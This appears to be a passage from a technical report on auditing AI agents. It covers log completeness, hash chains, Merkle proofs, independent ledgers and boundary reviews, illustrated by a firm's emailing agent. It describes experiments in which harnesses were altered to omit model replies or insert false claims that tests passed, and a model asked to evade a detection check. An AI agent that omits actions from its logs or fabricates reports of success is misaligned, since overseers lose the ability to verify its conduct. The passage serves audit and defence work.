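In the first state, the auditor has only the configuration. It shows that the agent has an email tool with no limit on the recipient's domain, and that an approval step is switched on. The agent's permissions therefore let it email anyone, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The auditor can't tell whether the March claim is true, because a configuration contains no emails.

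In the second case, three records match for an email sent on 4 March. The agent's log refers to a grant, and the server's log shows that the employee approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and hash. The gateway delivered the message four seconds later and computed the same hash. This email met the policy, but the claim about March still isn't supported because the auditor has to match every other delivery too.

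An email sent to a press address on 6 March illustrates the third state. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat interface, under the employee's account, but no grant. The gateway delivered the email, but the server's log contains no grant covering it. If the server's log is complete, the March claim is contradicted. The employee may well have wanted to send the email, and the verdict doesn't imply otherwise.

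The server's log has to be complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued the grant, which may be much longer than the minutes before the email. If grants last a week, the auditor needs a week of the log. Grants that last only an hour make both violations and compliance easier to prove, because the auditor needs less of the log.

In the fourth state, the agent's log for another email has neither a grant nor the correlation identifier that would link it to the other logs. The firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. No surviving record contains a grant, but the lost log might have. The verdict is therefore undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

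In the fifth, the agent's log carries valid signatures, and each entry includes a hash of the one before it. It lists three external emails with attachments. The gateway shows four from the agent's account, and the server has no grant for the fourth. The agent may have sent it outside its usual path, or the log may have dropped the entry. But a person might also have used the account, in which case the email is outside the claim. Until another record identifies the sender, this email is undecidable. The firm could avoid the problem next time by having the gateway record which program sent each message. (Why valid signatures don't rule out a missing entry is a subject for the next section.)

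### Why one exception is enough

The email to the press address contradicts the claim about the whole month, no matter how many other emails were properly approved, because the claim covers every email. One authenticated violation is enough to refute a universal claim, but an auditor can support it only by knowing that the list of emails is complete and finding that each one complied. If the auditor can't determine whether even one email complied, the claim isn't supported. An agent's own log can't support the claim by itself, because it might omit an email that violated the rule.

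Checking a sample of an agent's actions can miss rare violations. Suppose the agent sent 400 emails with attachments in March and four of them had no grant. An auditor who checks 25 at random has about a 77% chance of missing all four. The auditor may not need to sample in this case, since a program can match all 400 emails to grants if the logs share identifiers.

A harder problem is that a claim about "every" case gives a firm with one lost log entry the same verdict as a firm with no logs. The firm could instead claim a rate, with a matching rule for deciding whether the claim holds. Zhao and colleagues don't develop this, but Creadore and Woakz (2026), in *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things*, use a method that would work. They audited records from an AI system called Praxa, in which 448 of 8,843 tool calls had no recorded duration. They calculated the share of calls below a time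 limit twice, first counting all the missing durations as above the limit and then counting them all as below it.

The same method applies to emails. Of 400, suppose 390 complied, two violated the policy and eight are undecidable. The true rate of compliance then lies between these limits:

$$\frac{390}{400} = 97.5\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{390+8}{400} = 99.5\%$$

The evidence supports a claim of at least 97%, but it isn't enough to decide whether a claim of at least 99% is true. The auditor still needs evidence that there were only 400 emails.

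### What the records must contain

Whether the auditor can reach any verdict depends on what the logs recorded. Nian and colleagues attach two metrics to each of their five dimensions of auditability. The first usually measures whether the evidence exists, and the second describes its quality or the resources needed to use it.

| Dimension | First metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Action coverage rate: the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record | Record fidelity: the average share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
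| Lifecycle coverage | Lifecycle phase coverage: the share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows | Gap burden: the total length of the missing phases, in steps or time |
| Policy checkability | Structural policy decidability rate: the share of policies that the record can decide | Audit detection latency: the delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
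| Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness: the share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started them | Attribution chain depth: the average number of links that an auditor can recover |
| Evidence integrity | Integrity strength: none, append-only, hash-chained or signed | Verification cost: the time needed to verify the whole record |

The two metrics in a row can differ widely. If the emailing agent's log has an entry for all 400 emails but each entry contains only the tool's name, coverage is 100% and fidelity is close to zero. A record with 90% of the phases might be missing one short retry or a phase of a thousand steps.

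Nian and colleagues call a system auditable when seven of these metrics reach thresholds that its operator has chosen. The definition leaves out detection latency, chain depth and verification cost. They offer no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and a threshold can be misleading for a claim about every action, because 99% coverage still leaves four of the 400 emails unrecorded.

Their proposition about missing fields has an exact form. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields that a policy $\pi$ requires, and let $\hat{F}(s; L)$ be the fields that the record $L$ contains about a step $s$. If some required field is missing from every step that could help decide the policy, the result is undecidable, written $\bot$:

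$$\exists f \in F_\pi:\ f \notin \hat{F}(s; L)\ \text{for every relevant } s \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(L) = \bot$$

Suppose the authorization server's log records the recipient, attachment and time of each grant, but not who approved it. The auditor can't check whether a partner approved every email to the press, whether anyone approved their own request, or whether the approver worked on the client's case. If the firm starts recording the approver, the auditor will be able to check these things only for grants made after the change.

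Taken literally, the proposition is slightly too strong. Its proof assumes that showing either compliance or a violation takes every required field. However, an email with no grant at all violates the rule about partners, and a complete grant log would establish this even without a field for the approver. It is safer to read the result as a limit on showing compliance, since fewer fields may be enough to show a violation.

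Draft standards don't necessarily prevent such gaps. A draft by Kasselman and colleagues lists the minimum contents of an audit record, including the agent's identity, the tool, the requested action and the time. The list doesn't include an action's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. Zhao and colleagues point out that a security guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, does call for recording them. A firm that recorded only the draft's minimum could not check P-7 from that log.

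### Other claims that operators make

The statement "Our agent is safe" doesn't meet the definition of a checkable claim because it has no policy, period, records or decision rule. The firm could replace it with several claims that an auditor can check, such as claims about approvals, file access and the model in use. Even if the evidence supported all of them, it wouldn't establish that the agent is safe, because the agent might cause harm that none of the policies cover.

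Zhao and colleagues work through six more common claims, including the one about approvals. "The deployed agent is the one we documented" is easier to settle than most. The records of a run must identify the model, its tool definitions, and controls such as the approval gate, and these must match the documented versions. A firm that documents only its model can't meet this test, because the model's documentation would still be accurate if someone switched off the approval gate on 12 March. The documentation templates in a July 2026 draft from NIST, the US standards institute, have the same limitation. They cover datasets and models, and NIST has left whole systems to later work.

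Claims about evaluations need a different decision rule. To check the claim "our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege" (an agent having more permissions than its task needs), the auditor needs the exact version tested, a result for each data source, a comparison with a trivial method, and a rerun with fixed software versions.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate this on their benchmark, CatchBench, which contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. A set of rules based on OWASP's guidance gets an overall F1 score of 0.654, only slightly better than the 0.601 from flagging every configuration. By source, the rules' score ranges from 0.411 to 0.961. They beat flagging everything on four sources and fall just below it on the other two. On the source where they score 0.961, a rule that looks only at the order in which tools appear scores 1.000, which suggests that the score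 there reflects how the dataset was built. If a vendor quoted only the 0.961, the figure would be accurate, but a customer could learn little from it about their own agents.

### Rules that need judgement

The claim "the agent follows policy P" can be audited only if a program or a person can apply the policy to the records. Nian and colleagues restrict their results to structural policies, such as a rule that a tool requires prior approval. They leave open whether a program could ever decide if an agent has followed a rule such as "disclose no information that could identify the customer." Better logs alone would not solve this, because whether a few individually harmless details together identify a customer depends on what the reader already knows, which the firm's logs don't record.

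The firm could replace the rule with a structural one that requires every attachment to pass through a particular version of a redaction tool before anyone can approve it. An auditor can check that, but the claim is now about the tool, and a document can pass through it and still identify the client.

Alternatively, the firm could have a person judge each document and record the decision. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) says such a record should let a later reader explain the decision, see how far anyone may rely on it, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes distinguishes conformance (the record has the right form), adequacy (its answers are specific enough to use), fidelity (it is true) and merits (the decision was right). Generic automated checks can settle only conformance.

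The distinction matters because people can fill in a form without giving reasons. EU law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict content. Brandes examined 25 published explanations from 25 platforms, and 18 had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule. A language model coded the explanations and Brandes checked the coding, so the exact number is uncertain.

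The objection therefore still holds for the policies that clients probably care about most. An auditor can establish that a named person reviewed each document under a stated rule, and whether that person gave reasons. Whether the document protected the client's identity remains a judgement, and Zhao and colleagues say their method cannot cover such rules.

### True claims that say little

An operator that chooses its own policy and scope can make an auditable claim very easy to meet. Creadore and Woakz found an example in a report on how Praxa's software selects tools. The report lists zero "gating failures", meaning failures that would block a release, but 27 of its 139 test cases failed. The policy exempted all 27 because the developers already knew about them. The two figures are consistent, but a reader who saw only the zero would get the wrong impression. The overall pass rate of 81%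 also depends on the mix of cases, since all 63 older cases passed but only 64% of the other 76 did.

Creadore and Woakz found a similar problem in a test of a method for shortening an agent's context, the text it carries from one call to the next. The reported saving was 94.39% of the input to the follow-up call. When they included the call that triggered the shortening, the saving fell to 46.54%. These figures come from a single run, but the difference shows how much the saving depends on which actions are counted.

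The March claim has the same weakness. If the agent sent 4,000 external emails and only 400 had attachments, the claim covers only a tenth of them, even if it is supported. The firm could also weaken P-7 in version 4 and report full compliance with it. An auditable claim lets the client see the policy, its version and the excluded actions, but the firm's choices may still be poor. The client would learn more if the firm also published how many emails fell outside the claim, and if somebody other than the firm helped set the policy.

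### An untested method

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their method, but they describe how someone could. The tester would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then delete fields or whole logs and re-sign a shortened log. Auditors would apply the rule to what remained. The test would measure how often they reached the right verdict, correctly answered "undecidable" or wrongly reported a contradiction, and how long each check took. Measuring whether two auditors with the same worksheet agree would also be useful, since the worksheet is largely meant to reduce disagreement between auditors.

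Brandes has run a small experiment of this kind on a related format, a template for recording individual decisions. He made 164 defective versions of three synthetic records, introducing one fault into each version. The only check his template currently implements rejected every version with a deleted required field and none of the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope were all empty. A false record passed this check and the three more demanding ones he designed.

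These results concern faults that Brandes planted himself, and they don't measure how well an auditor would do with a worksheet. They do suggest that a firm shouldn't rely on software to confirm that its worksheets are in order. One violation logically refutes a claim about every email, so that argument doesn't need an experiment. But a firm deciding whether to adopt the method would want to know how many of its claims would be undecidable, and nobody has yet measured that on a deployed agent. The report later shows what a completed worksheet looks like in a full audit file.

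## Logs that are unaltered and logs that are complete

In the last of the March claim's five states, the emailing agent's log has valid signatures, but the mail gateway delivered an email that the log doesn't list. The log has integrity, meaning nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them, but it may not be complete. Programmers have had good ways to prove integrity for decades, and operators often present the result as an audit trail, but completeness needs a different kind of evidence.

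### Hash chains and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value. SHA-256, a common choice for agent logs, gives 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. An auditor who has the hash of a log entry can therefore detect any later change to that entry.

A hash chain extends this to the whole log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' tool calls from a separate machine, gives each row a sequence number, the hash of the row before it, and a hash of its own. If $e_i$ is the content of row $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the row's own hash is

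$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, i,\, e_i)$$

Suppose someone in the firm's IT department changes the recipient in row 57 of the emailing agent's log. The auditor's software recomputes the chain from the first row and finds that row 57 no longer matches its hash. If that person also replaced the hash, the software finds a mismatch at row 58, which still contains the old one. The software in *aiAuthZ* reports the first break and whether it is a gap in the numbering, a wrong link or changed content.

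However, someone who edits a row can also recompute the hash of every row after it. Hash functions are public, so anyone who can write to the log can produce a chain that verifies. Digital signatures make this harder. The harness signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Staff without the secret key can't forge an entry, but the firm normally holds the key, so it can rewrite the log and sign it again.

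*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of a log kept as a signed chain. Verification caught forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments, but it did not catch entries deleted from the end. A chain of 90 rows remains valid after someone removes the last ten, because nothing in it records how long it should be.

### Outside checkpoints and Merkle proofs

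The remedy is to give a checkpoint, which is the latest hash and the number of rows, to someone outside the firm's control. If the firm sends one to its auditor every night, the auditor can check the log against it later. Any change to a row from before the checkpoint will produce the wrong hash, and a shortened log will have too few rows. *aiAuthZ* supplies the latest hash for this purpose and acknowledges that without an outside copy, an administrator could rewrite the whole table unnoticed.

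A checkpoint protects only the rows that existed when the firm sent it. If the firm sends checkpoints nightly, it can still rewrite an afternoon's rows until that night. Everyone who relies on the log also needs to see the same checkpoints, because otherwise the firm could keep two versions of the log and show them to different clients.

Chains are inconvenient for checking a single entry. A client who wants to confirm one email has to work through every later row to reach the latest hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For a log of eight entries, the program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one. The firm puts this last hash, called the root, in the checkpoint.

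Suppose the client has a copy of entry 3. The firm supplies three more hashes: $h_4$ for entry 4, $h_{12}$ for the pair before it, and $h_{5678}$ for the other half of the tree. The client hashes entry 3 and computes

$$H\big(H(h_{12},\, H(h_3, h_4)),\; h_{5678}\big)$$

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, entry 3 was in the log when the firm made the checkpoint. This is an inclusion proof. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log with 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a chain, checking the first entry could take a hash for each of the 1,048,575 later entries, about 34 million bytes.

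A consistency proof shows that the current log still begins with the log behind an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the earlier checkpoint covered six entries, so its root was $H(h_{1234}, h_{56})$, and the log now has eight. The firm supplies $h_{1234}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$. The auditor combines the first two and compares the result with the old root, then computes

$$H\big(h_{1234},\, H(h_{56}, h_{78})\big)$$

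and compares it with the new one. If both match, the first six entries are the same and in the same order. The auditor can establish this without reading any of the entries, and for a log of a million entries the proof takes only about 20 hashes.

### Attested execution

These techniques protect an entry only after it is written. If the firm modified its harness to write false entries, the harness could still hash, sign and checkpoint them correctly.

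Attested execution makes it harder for a machine's administrator to tamper with the logging program. The processor runs the program in a protected area that the administrator can't alter, hashes it as it loads, and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with that of the approved program. A match is evidence that the approved program wrote the log.

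*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) ranks evidence by the strongest adversary it can withstand, as part of a scale of auditor independence. A Merkle log with an outside witness withstands tampering after the firm has committed to an entry. Attested execution also withstands fabrication before that point. Both protections hold only if nobody has compromised the witness or the hardware.

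| What happens to the log | Hash chain alone | With an outside checkpoint | With an attested logging program as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator edits an old entry and nothing else | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| An administrator edits an entry and recomputes every later hash | Missed | Detected if the entry is older than the checkpoint | Detected if the program signs entries with a key that never leaves the protected area |
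| An administrator deletes the newest entries | Missed | Detected if they are older than the checkpoint | Detected if they are older than the checkpoint |
| A modified logging program writes a false entry | Missed | Missed | Detected, because the program's hash is wrong |
| The approved program never records an event | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A genuine record can also cover less than its reader assumes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification provider that hashed the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the software stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. Those hashes were correct for the content the software had read, but they didn't cover the whole page.

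One proposal is that every important record should state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why. For the firm's log, the statement might read "all messages from the emailing agent's account in March, except those without attachments; export finished". This would help an auditor notice a gap, but the firm writes the statement, so the auditor still has to test it.

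### The two-worlds argument

Zhao and colleagues prove that nothing done to the agent's log alone can establish that it is complete. In their model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own log and may sign it. This party may leave out actions but never records one that didn't happen. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

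In one possible version of March, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with grants. In another, it also sends email *c*, which has no grant, and leaves *c* out of its log. The claim that every email had a grant is true only in the first version, but the agent's log is the same in both. A rule that uses only this log therefore has to give both versions the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the second and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

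In general, no sound rule can ever return "supported" if a violating action could always have happened without changing any independent record available to the auditor. Signatures and checkpoints of the agent's entries don't help. The harness never hashed an entry for *c*, so the signed log and its checkpoint are also identical in the two versions.

The gateway's log contains *c* only in the second version. If the authorization server's log is complete and has no grant for *c*, it contradicts the claim. If the gateway delivered only *a* and *b*, the auditor can rule out the second version only by knowing that no email can leave by another route. Zhao and colleagues say they have shown that independent evidence is necessary, but not that it is sufficient.

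Professional auditors accept a small risk of error, whereas a sound rule is never wrong. An auditor could therefore reasonably argue, without contradicting the proof, that a log is probably complete because a well-tested harness rarely drops an entry. But the auditor would need an estimate of how often harnesses drop entries, and that estimate can't come from the log under examination.

The assumption that the agent never invents an action may also seem too generous. Without it, the impossibility result would still hold, because an agent that can invent log entries has more ways to deceive an auditor. But findings of contradiction would be weaker, because an invented entry could make a month of compliant emails appear to contain a violation.

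### What harnesses record

In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues measured how well people, language models and software can check the records that real harnesses write. The researchers, based mainly at two universities in Singapore, registered their experiments in advance and report that 45 of their 59 predictions for the later experiments held as written.

A survey of sixteen open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen have no append-only log. The other three do, but the framework itself writes the log, and only one of them adds a checksum.

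A language model made these judgements by reading the source code, and it had to quote a file and line for each. A model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that qualified. People checked a sample of the first model's judgements about other properties and agreed with 26 of 33. That is just under the 80% minimum that Dai and colleagues had set, so they make no claims about those properties. The sample didn't include the finding about outside checks, so the only evidence for that finding is the two models' judgements.

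Next they tested whether a hash chain would reveal a record that was false from the start. They added a chain to aider, a coding agent, and altered the program to write false records during 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In the other 14 it added a paragraph that the model never wrote, claiming that all the tests had passed. The chain verified on all 28, as the theory predicts, because the program computed each hash from the false text.

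Records can also be incomplete without any interference. SWE-agent, a research harness for coding, accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, the harness refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the refusal. The same happens if a call contains an argument the harness rejects. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records were missing calls the model had made, for a total of 37 out of 412 calls. Nobody had altered the program or the files, and an attested copy of the official release would have dropped the same calls.

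Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records (9%) from five harnesses would mislead a reader. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent, so the overall rate is a poor guide to any particular harness.

### Whether readers notice

An experienced reader might still sense that something is wrong with a false record. To test this, Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and made one change to each copy, by removing a passage, rewriting one or adding an invented one. Readers saw one copy at a time and judged whether someone had altered it.

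| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 44 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 43 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 29 points |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% | 27 points |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records as altered. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of false alarms, but if ten of a firm's 1,000 records were altered, a reader with the same accuracy would still flag about 50 clean records along with about five of the altered ones.

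These figures apply to careful alterations. Dai and colleagues repaired their method five times, until a model shown both copies side by side couldn't reliably pick the altered one. A model from another vendor still picked correctly in 61% of pairs, so the changes weren't perfectly hidden.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 unaltered ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected unaltered records more often (11 of 14) than those with a missing reply (8 of 14). The models did much better with the invented paragraph, which claimed a test run without any test output. Claude flagged it all 14 times. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the paragraph as the agent's own report every time.

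The three models that read the records named the software fault in 74% to 91% of the runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. They were less good at judging their own evidence. When asked which of their quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words, all three overstated the share, by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. An auditor who asks a language model to summarise a log should therefore not rely on it to judge how well the log supports the summary.

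### A second record outside the harness

Dai and colleagues propose keeping a second log, written outside the harness, rather than finding better ways to read the existing one. Any harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings, so they recorded events at both points. A proxy, a program that passes messages between the harness and the model, logged every request and reply. Other software logged each process that started and each file that changed. These records form a ledger that the harness can't edit. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest row.

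A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. Passages missing from the record are omissions, and passages that appear only in the record were invented or rewritten. Each record format needs a short set of rules for dividing a file into comparable passages. Some formats also need exemptions for text that a harness may legitimately write itself, such as a notice that an action did not run.

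| Test | Falsified records found | Clean records flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Aider writes false records as it runs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered copies, with the rules written on the same set of runs | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Altered copies from new runs, each read alone | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named in advance, 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
| Rules fixed before the runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
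| Rules fixed before the runs, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the test on new runs, the comparison found 38 of 43 inventions, all 28 rewritten passages and 43 of 44 omissions. The test's low false-alarm rate isn't convincing by itself, because Dai and colleagues added some of the exemptions after reading the records. Most of the 37 flagged records had the same harmless cause. A run's final tool output never goes back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic has no copy of it.

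The next test is more persuasive because Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before the 84 runs began. The check for inventions flagged none of the clean records. The check for omissions flagged 15, all of them SWE-agent records with real missing calls. To make sure the rules weren't simply too lenient, they also compared 199 clean records with ledgers from different tasks, and the program flagged every one.

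The check missed two of the 66 alterations. One was an omission, and the other changed "failed" to "passed" in a run's final test output. For that last step, the ledger has only the exit code, a number that shows whether the process succeeded. Five of the six misses in the earlier test were inventions. Three of these repeated text already in the ledger, and two were in parts of the record that the rules don't check. Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the rules and asked it to evade them. It found one weakness, which they repaired. The repaired check withstood a second round but produced a few more false alarms.

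In another experiment, a modified harness reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in the record. The false result also entered the ledger of model traffic, so comparing the record with the ledger would not have revealed the change. Checking the exit codes revealed it in all 11 runs where it occurred and produced no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. This is a reason for auditors to prefer records made where an action takes effect.

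### Who controls the ledger

The method assumes that the harness can't write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. In the 84 runs with fixed rules, Dai and colleagues enforced this by isolating the harness from the network, and no outside connection succeeded.

They also assume that the ledger's operator is honest. This is a much bigger assumption in an audit, because the operator's own claim is in question. If the firm ran both its harness and the ledger, it could falsify them together.

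The model vendor's records can provide a partial check against this. Dai and colleagues retrieved the vendor's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and each matched the ledger's copy. But in later runs with two other harnesses, the vendor returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316. A vendor's copy also covers only what passed between the harness and the model. It might show that the emailing agent asked to send a message, but not that the gateway delivered it.

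The experiments are small, covering five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, with a single operator. Only two of the harnesses, aider and mini-SWE-agent, wrote false records as they ran. None of the agents sent email or worked for a client. The detection rates therefore don't predict how well the method would work at the firm, though the reason for wanting a second writer applies equally there.

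### Reconciling the firm's logs

The gateway already keeps a second record of the firm's emails, since every message passes through it. A program could run the tests for completeness and occurrence on every email in March instead of a few. It should also compare the recipient and the attachment's hash in each matching pair of records, because a difference means at least one record is wrong.

Some mismatches will have harmless causes. A message may bounce, the harness may retry a failed send, or an email logged at 23:59 on 31 March may reach the gateway in April. The firm and the auditor should agree on how to treat these cases before they look at the results. In the *Hearsay* tests, exemptions added afterwards reduced the false alarms from 37 to 1. A firm under pressure could explain away real omissions in the same way.

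A clean month also doesn't show that the log will stay complete during a fault. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for enforcing signed limits on agents' actions, includes a plan to test this by restarting its proxy and interrupting the service that makes its decisions. The test would measure what share of the calls seen at the receiving system have a log record. The target is 100%, and any gap counts as a defect. *Mandato* reports no results yet, but the firm could run a similar test by restarting its harness while the agent sends messages to a test address.

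If an agent's actions leave no trace outside the harness, the firm has to add a second system outside the harness to log them, and it has to do this before the start of the period it wants to make claims about.

### The cost of keeping records

The cryptography itself takes very little time. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports about 0.1 milliseconds to sign a record and less than 0.015 milliseconds to extend a hash chain. *AuditWeave* (2026) recorded about 44,600 chained events per second on one processor core. That was 93 times slower than adding entries to an ordinary list in memory, but it took only about 0.02 milliseconds per event.

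Intercepting each call and checking it against policy takes longer. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a guard that does this and also keeps a signed, hash-chained log. Nian and colleagues, who include two of the guard's three developers, used it in their test. Yuan, Su and Zhao measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, with delays under 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of 1,000 consecutive calls and under 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. Model responses typically take between one and 30 seconds, so a user would be unlikely to notice the delay.

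An outside ledger also adds little overhead. Dai and colleagues measured a median delay of about one millisecond at their proxy. The ledger needs only about 1.08 times the storage of the records it checks, although their version used 2.78 times because it saved repeated copies of files that two of the harnesses kept rewriting.

Developers took all of these measurements on their own systems, mostly on one machine, and *Agent Trust Infrastructure* notes that its own tests didn't cover heavy load or thousands of agents. Finding someone outside the agent's team to run the second writer, and investigating every mismatch, are probably bigger obstacles than speed. A second log of emails also gives the firm another store of confidential data to protect.

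### When logs are lost

A firm that loses one log may be able to rebuild part of it from records that other parties hold. Dai and colleagues reconstructed their ledger of model calls from the vendor's copies and got the same findings on all 84 runs. But they retrieved those copies within 24 hours, and an auditor who arrives months later may find that the vendor has deleted them. If the emailing agent's log disappeared, the gateway could still show which messages left the firm, but not which drafts a policy check had blocked.

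Sometimes only the final text survives. Nian and colleagues describe a method called implicit execution tracing, which slightly changes each agent's choice of words as it writes. Someone with the key can later detect the pattern and estimate which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, the method matched between 82% and 87% of the tokens (the small units of text that models produce) to the correct agent.

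In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, attribution fell sharply, to between 21% and 24%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so this is hard to count as useful recovery unless the measure is stricter than simple accuracy. Other methods scored between 0% and 4%, well below chance, which suggests the measure may be stricter.

Even at its best, the method could show the firm only that the reading agent wrote the sentence about the client's planned purchase. It couldn't show whether anyone approved the email, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that it can't check policies or repair altered records. It also has to be in place before the agents write anything, and the firm would probably need the model vendor's cooperation to set it up.

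### Article 12 and the logging standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime. Under the July 2026 amendment, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to, so the firm can't assume that Article 12 does or doesn't apply to its document agents.

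Zhao and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify who must write the log. A log written entirely by the harness could therefore meet the requirement and still leave an auditor unable to tell whether it is complete. The draft standard for agent authorization that Zhao and colleagues use for P-7 goes further on integrity by requiring tamper-evident audit records, but this too protects only the entries that exist.

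Two standards that cover AI system logging were close to completion in September 2026. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 had been at the final-draft stage since 28 August, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 was "under approval" on 29 September. Zhao and colleagues couldn't obtain either text, so they don't know whether the drafts deal with completeness. They recommend that standards require a named second writer for every class of consequential action, and that operators routinely compare the second writer's records with the agent's own.

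## How to show that a boundary holds

Complete logs for March can show whether every email with an attachment had a grant, but they can't show that the mail gateway would have stopped one without a grant, because the agent may never have tried to send such an email. To find out, somebody has to try sending one. A boundary review is a dated, repeated check that combines such attempts with an inspection of the configuration and a comparison of the operating records.

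### Existing, enforced and kept

When a firm says that a boundary holds, it may mean that the rule exists, that something enforces it, or that the firm kept it. For policy P-7, the rule exists if the policy is in force and the gateway has a setting that implements it. The gateway enforces the rule if it blocks any email that breaks it. The firm kept the rule in March if no email broke it that month. A firm can keep a rule by luck while nothing enforces it, and a gateway that enforces the rule today may have let through an email that broke it before somebody switched the check on.

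SP 800-53A, NIST's guide to assessing security and privacy controls, gives assessors three methods. They can examine documents, settings and records; interview the people involved; or test a mechanism by operating it under set conditions and comparing the result with the expected one. The table applies these methods to the firm.

| Method | What the reviewer does | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
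|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the policy and settings | Reads P-7 and the gateway's rules | The rule exists on the date of the export | Whether the software applies the rule correctly |
| Examine operating records | Matches March's deliveries with grants | The firm kept the rule in March, if the records are complete | Whether anything would have stopped a violation |
| Interview | Asks approvers and administrators how they work | What people understand the rule to be, and who handles exceptions | Whether the system behaves as they describe |
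| Test | Tries to send emails with and without grants | The gateway enforced the rule under the conditions of the test | Whether it did so last month or would under other conditions |

Interviews are the weakest evidence about the system, but they often show a reviewer where to look. An administrator may remember a temporary exemption that nobody wrote down, or an employee may mention approving emails on a phone that doesn't display attachments.

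Chung and Badhe use a similar ranking in their audits of on-device AI. A policy statement gets the lowest of four evidence grades, and a design or configuration that someone can inspect gets the second. The third requires a record of an actual run or a completed evaluation. The highest requires the evaluator to include forbidden cases in the tests, state the tests' coverage and uncertainty, and rerun them after changes. A log format without a collected log gets only the second grade. Chung and Badhe record the grade separately from the test result because strong evidence may show that a control fails.

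### A review of the document agents

Suppose the firm reviews its email boundary in early April 2026. The reviewer works in compliance and doesn't administer the gateway or the agents. One person produces each piece of the review, and a second person checks it.

| Step | Who produces it | How a second person checks it |
|---|---|---|
| State the limit | The policy owner writes the rule | The reviewer drafts a permitted and a forbidden case for each clause, and the owner confirms them |
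| Extract the configuration | The gateway's administrator exports the settings in force | The reviewer repeats the export with a read-only account and compares the hashes |
| Compare the two | The reviewer lists every difference | A colleague compares some of the settings again without seeing the list |
| Test | A test engineer attempts permitted and forbidden actions | The reviewer reads the test gateway's log and mailbox, and repeats some attempts |
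| Reconcile the records | The reviewer matches deliveries with grants | An analyst repeats the match from the original exports |
| Record exceptions | The reviewer keeps the register | The policy owner checks that every failed test and unmatched email has an entry |
| Fix and retest | The administrator changes the system | Someone who didn't make the change repeats all the tests |
| Sign | The policy owner and the reviewer sign a dated statement | A reader compares the hashes in the statement with the saved files |

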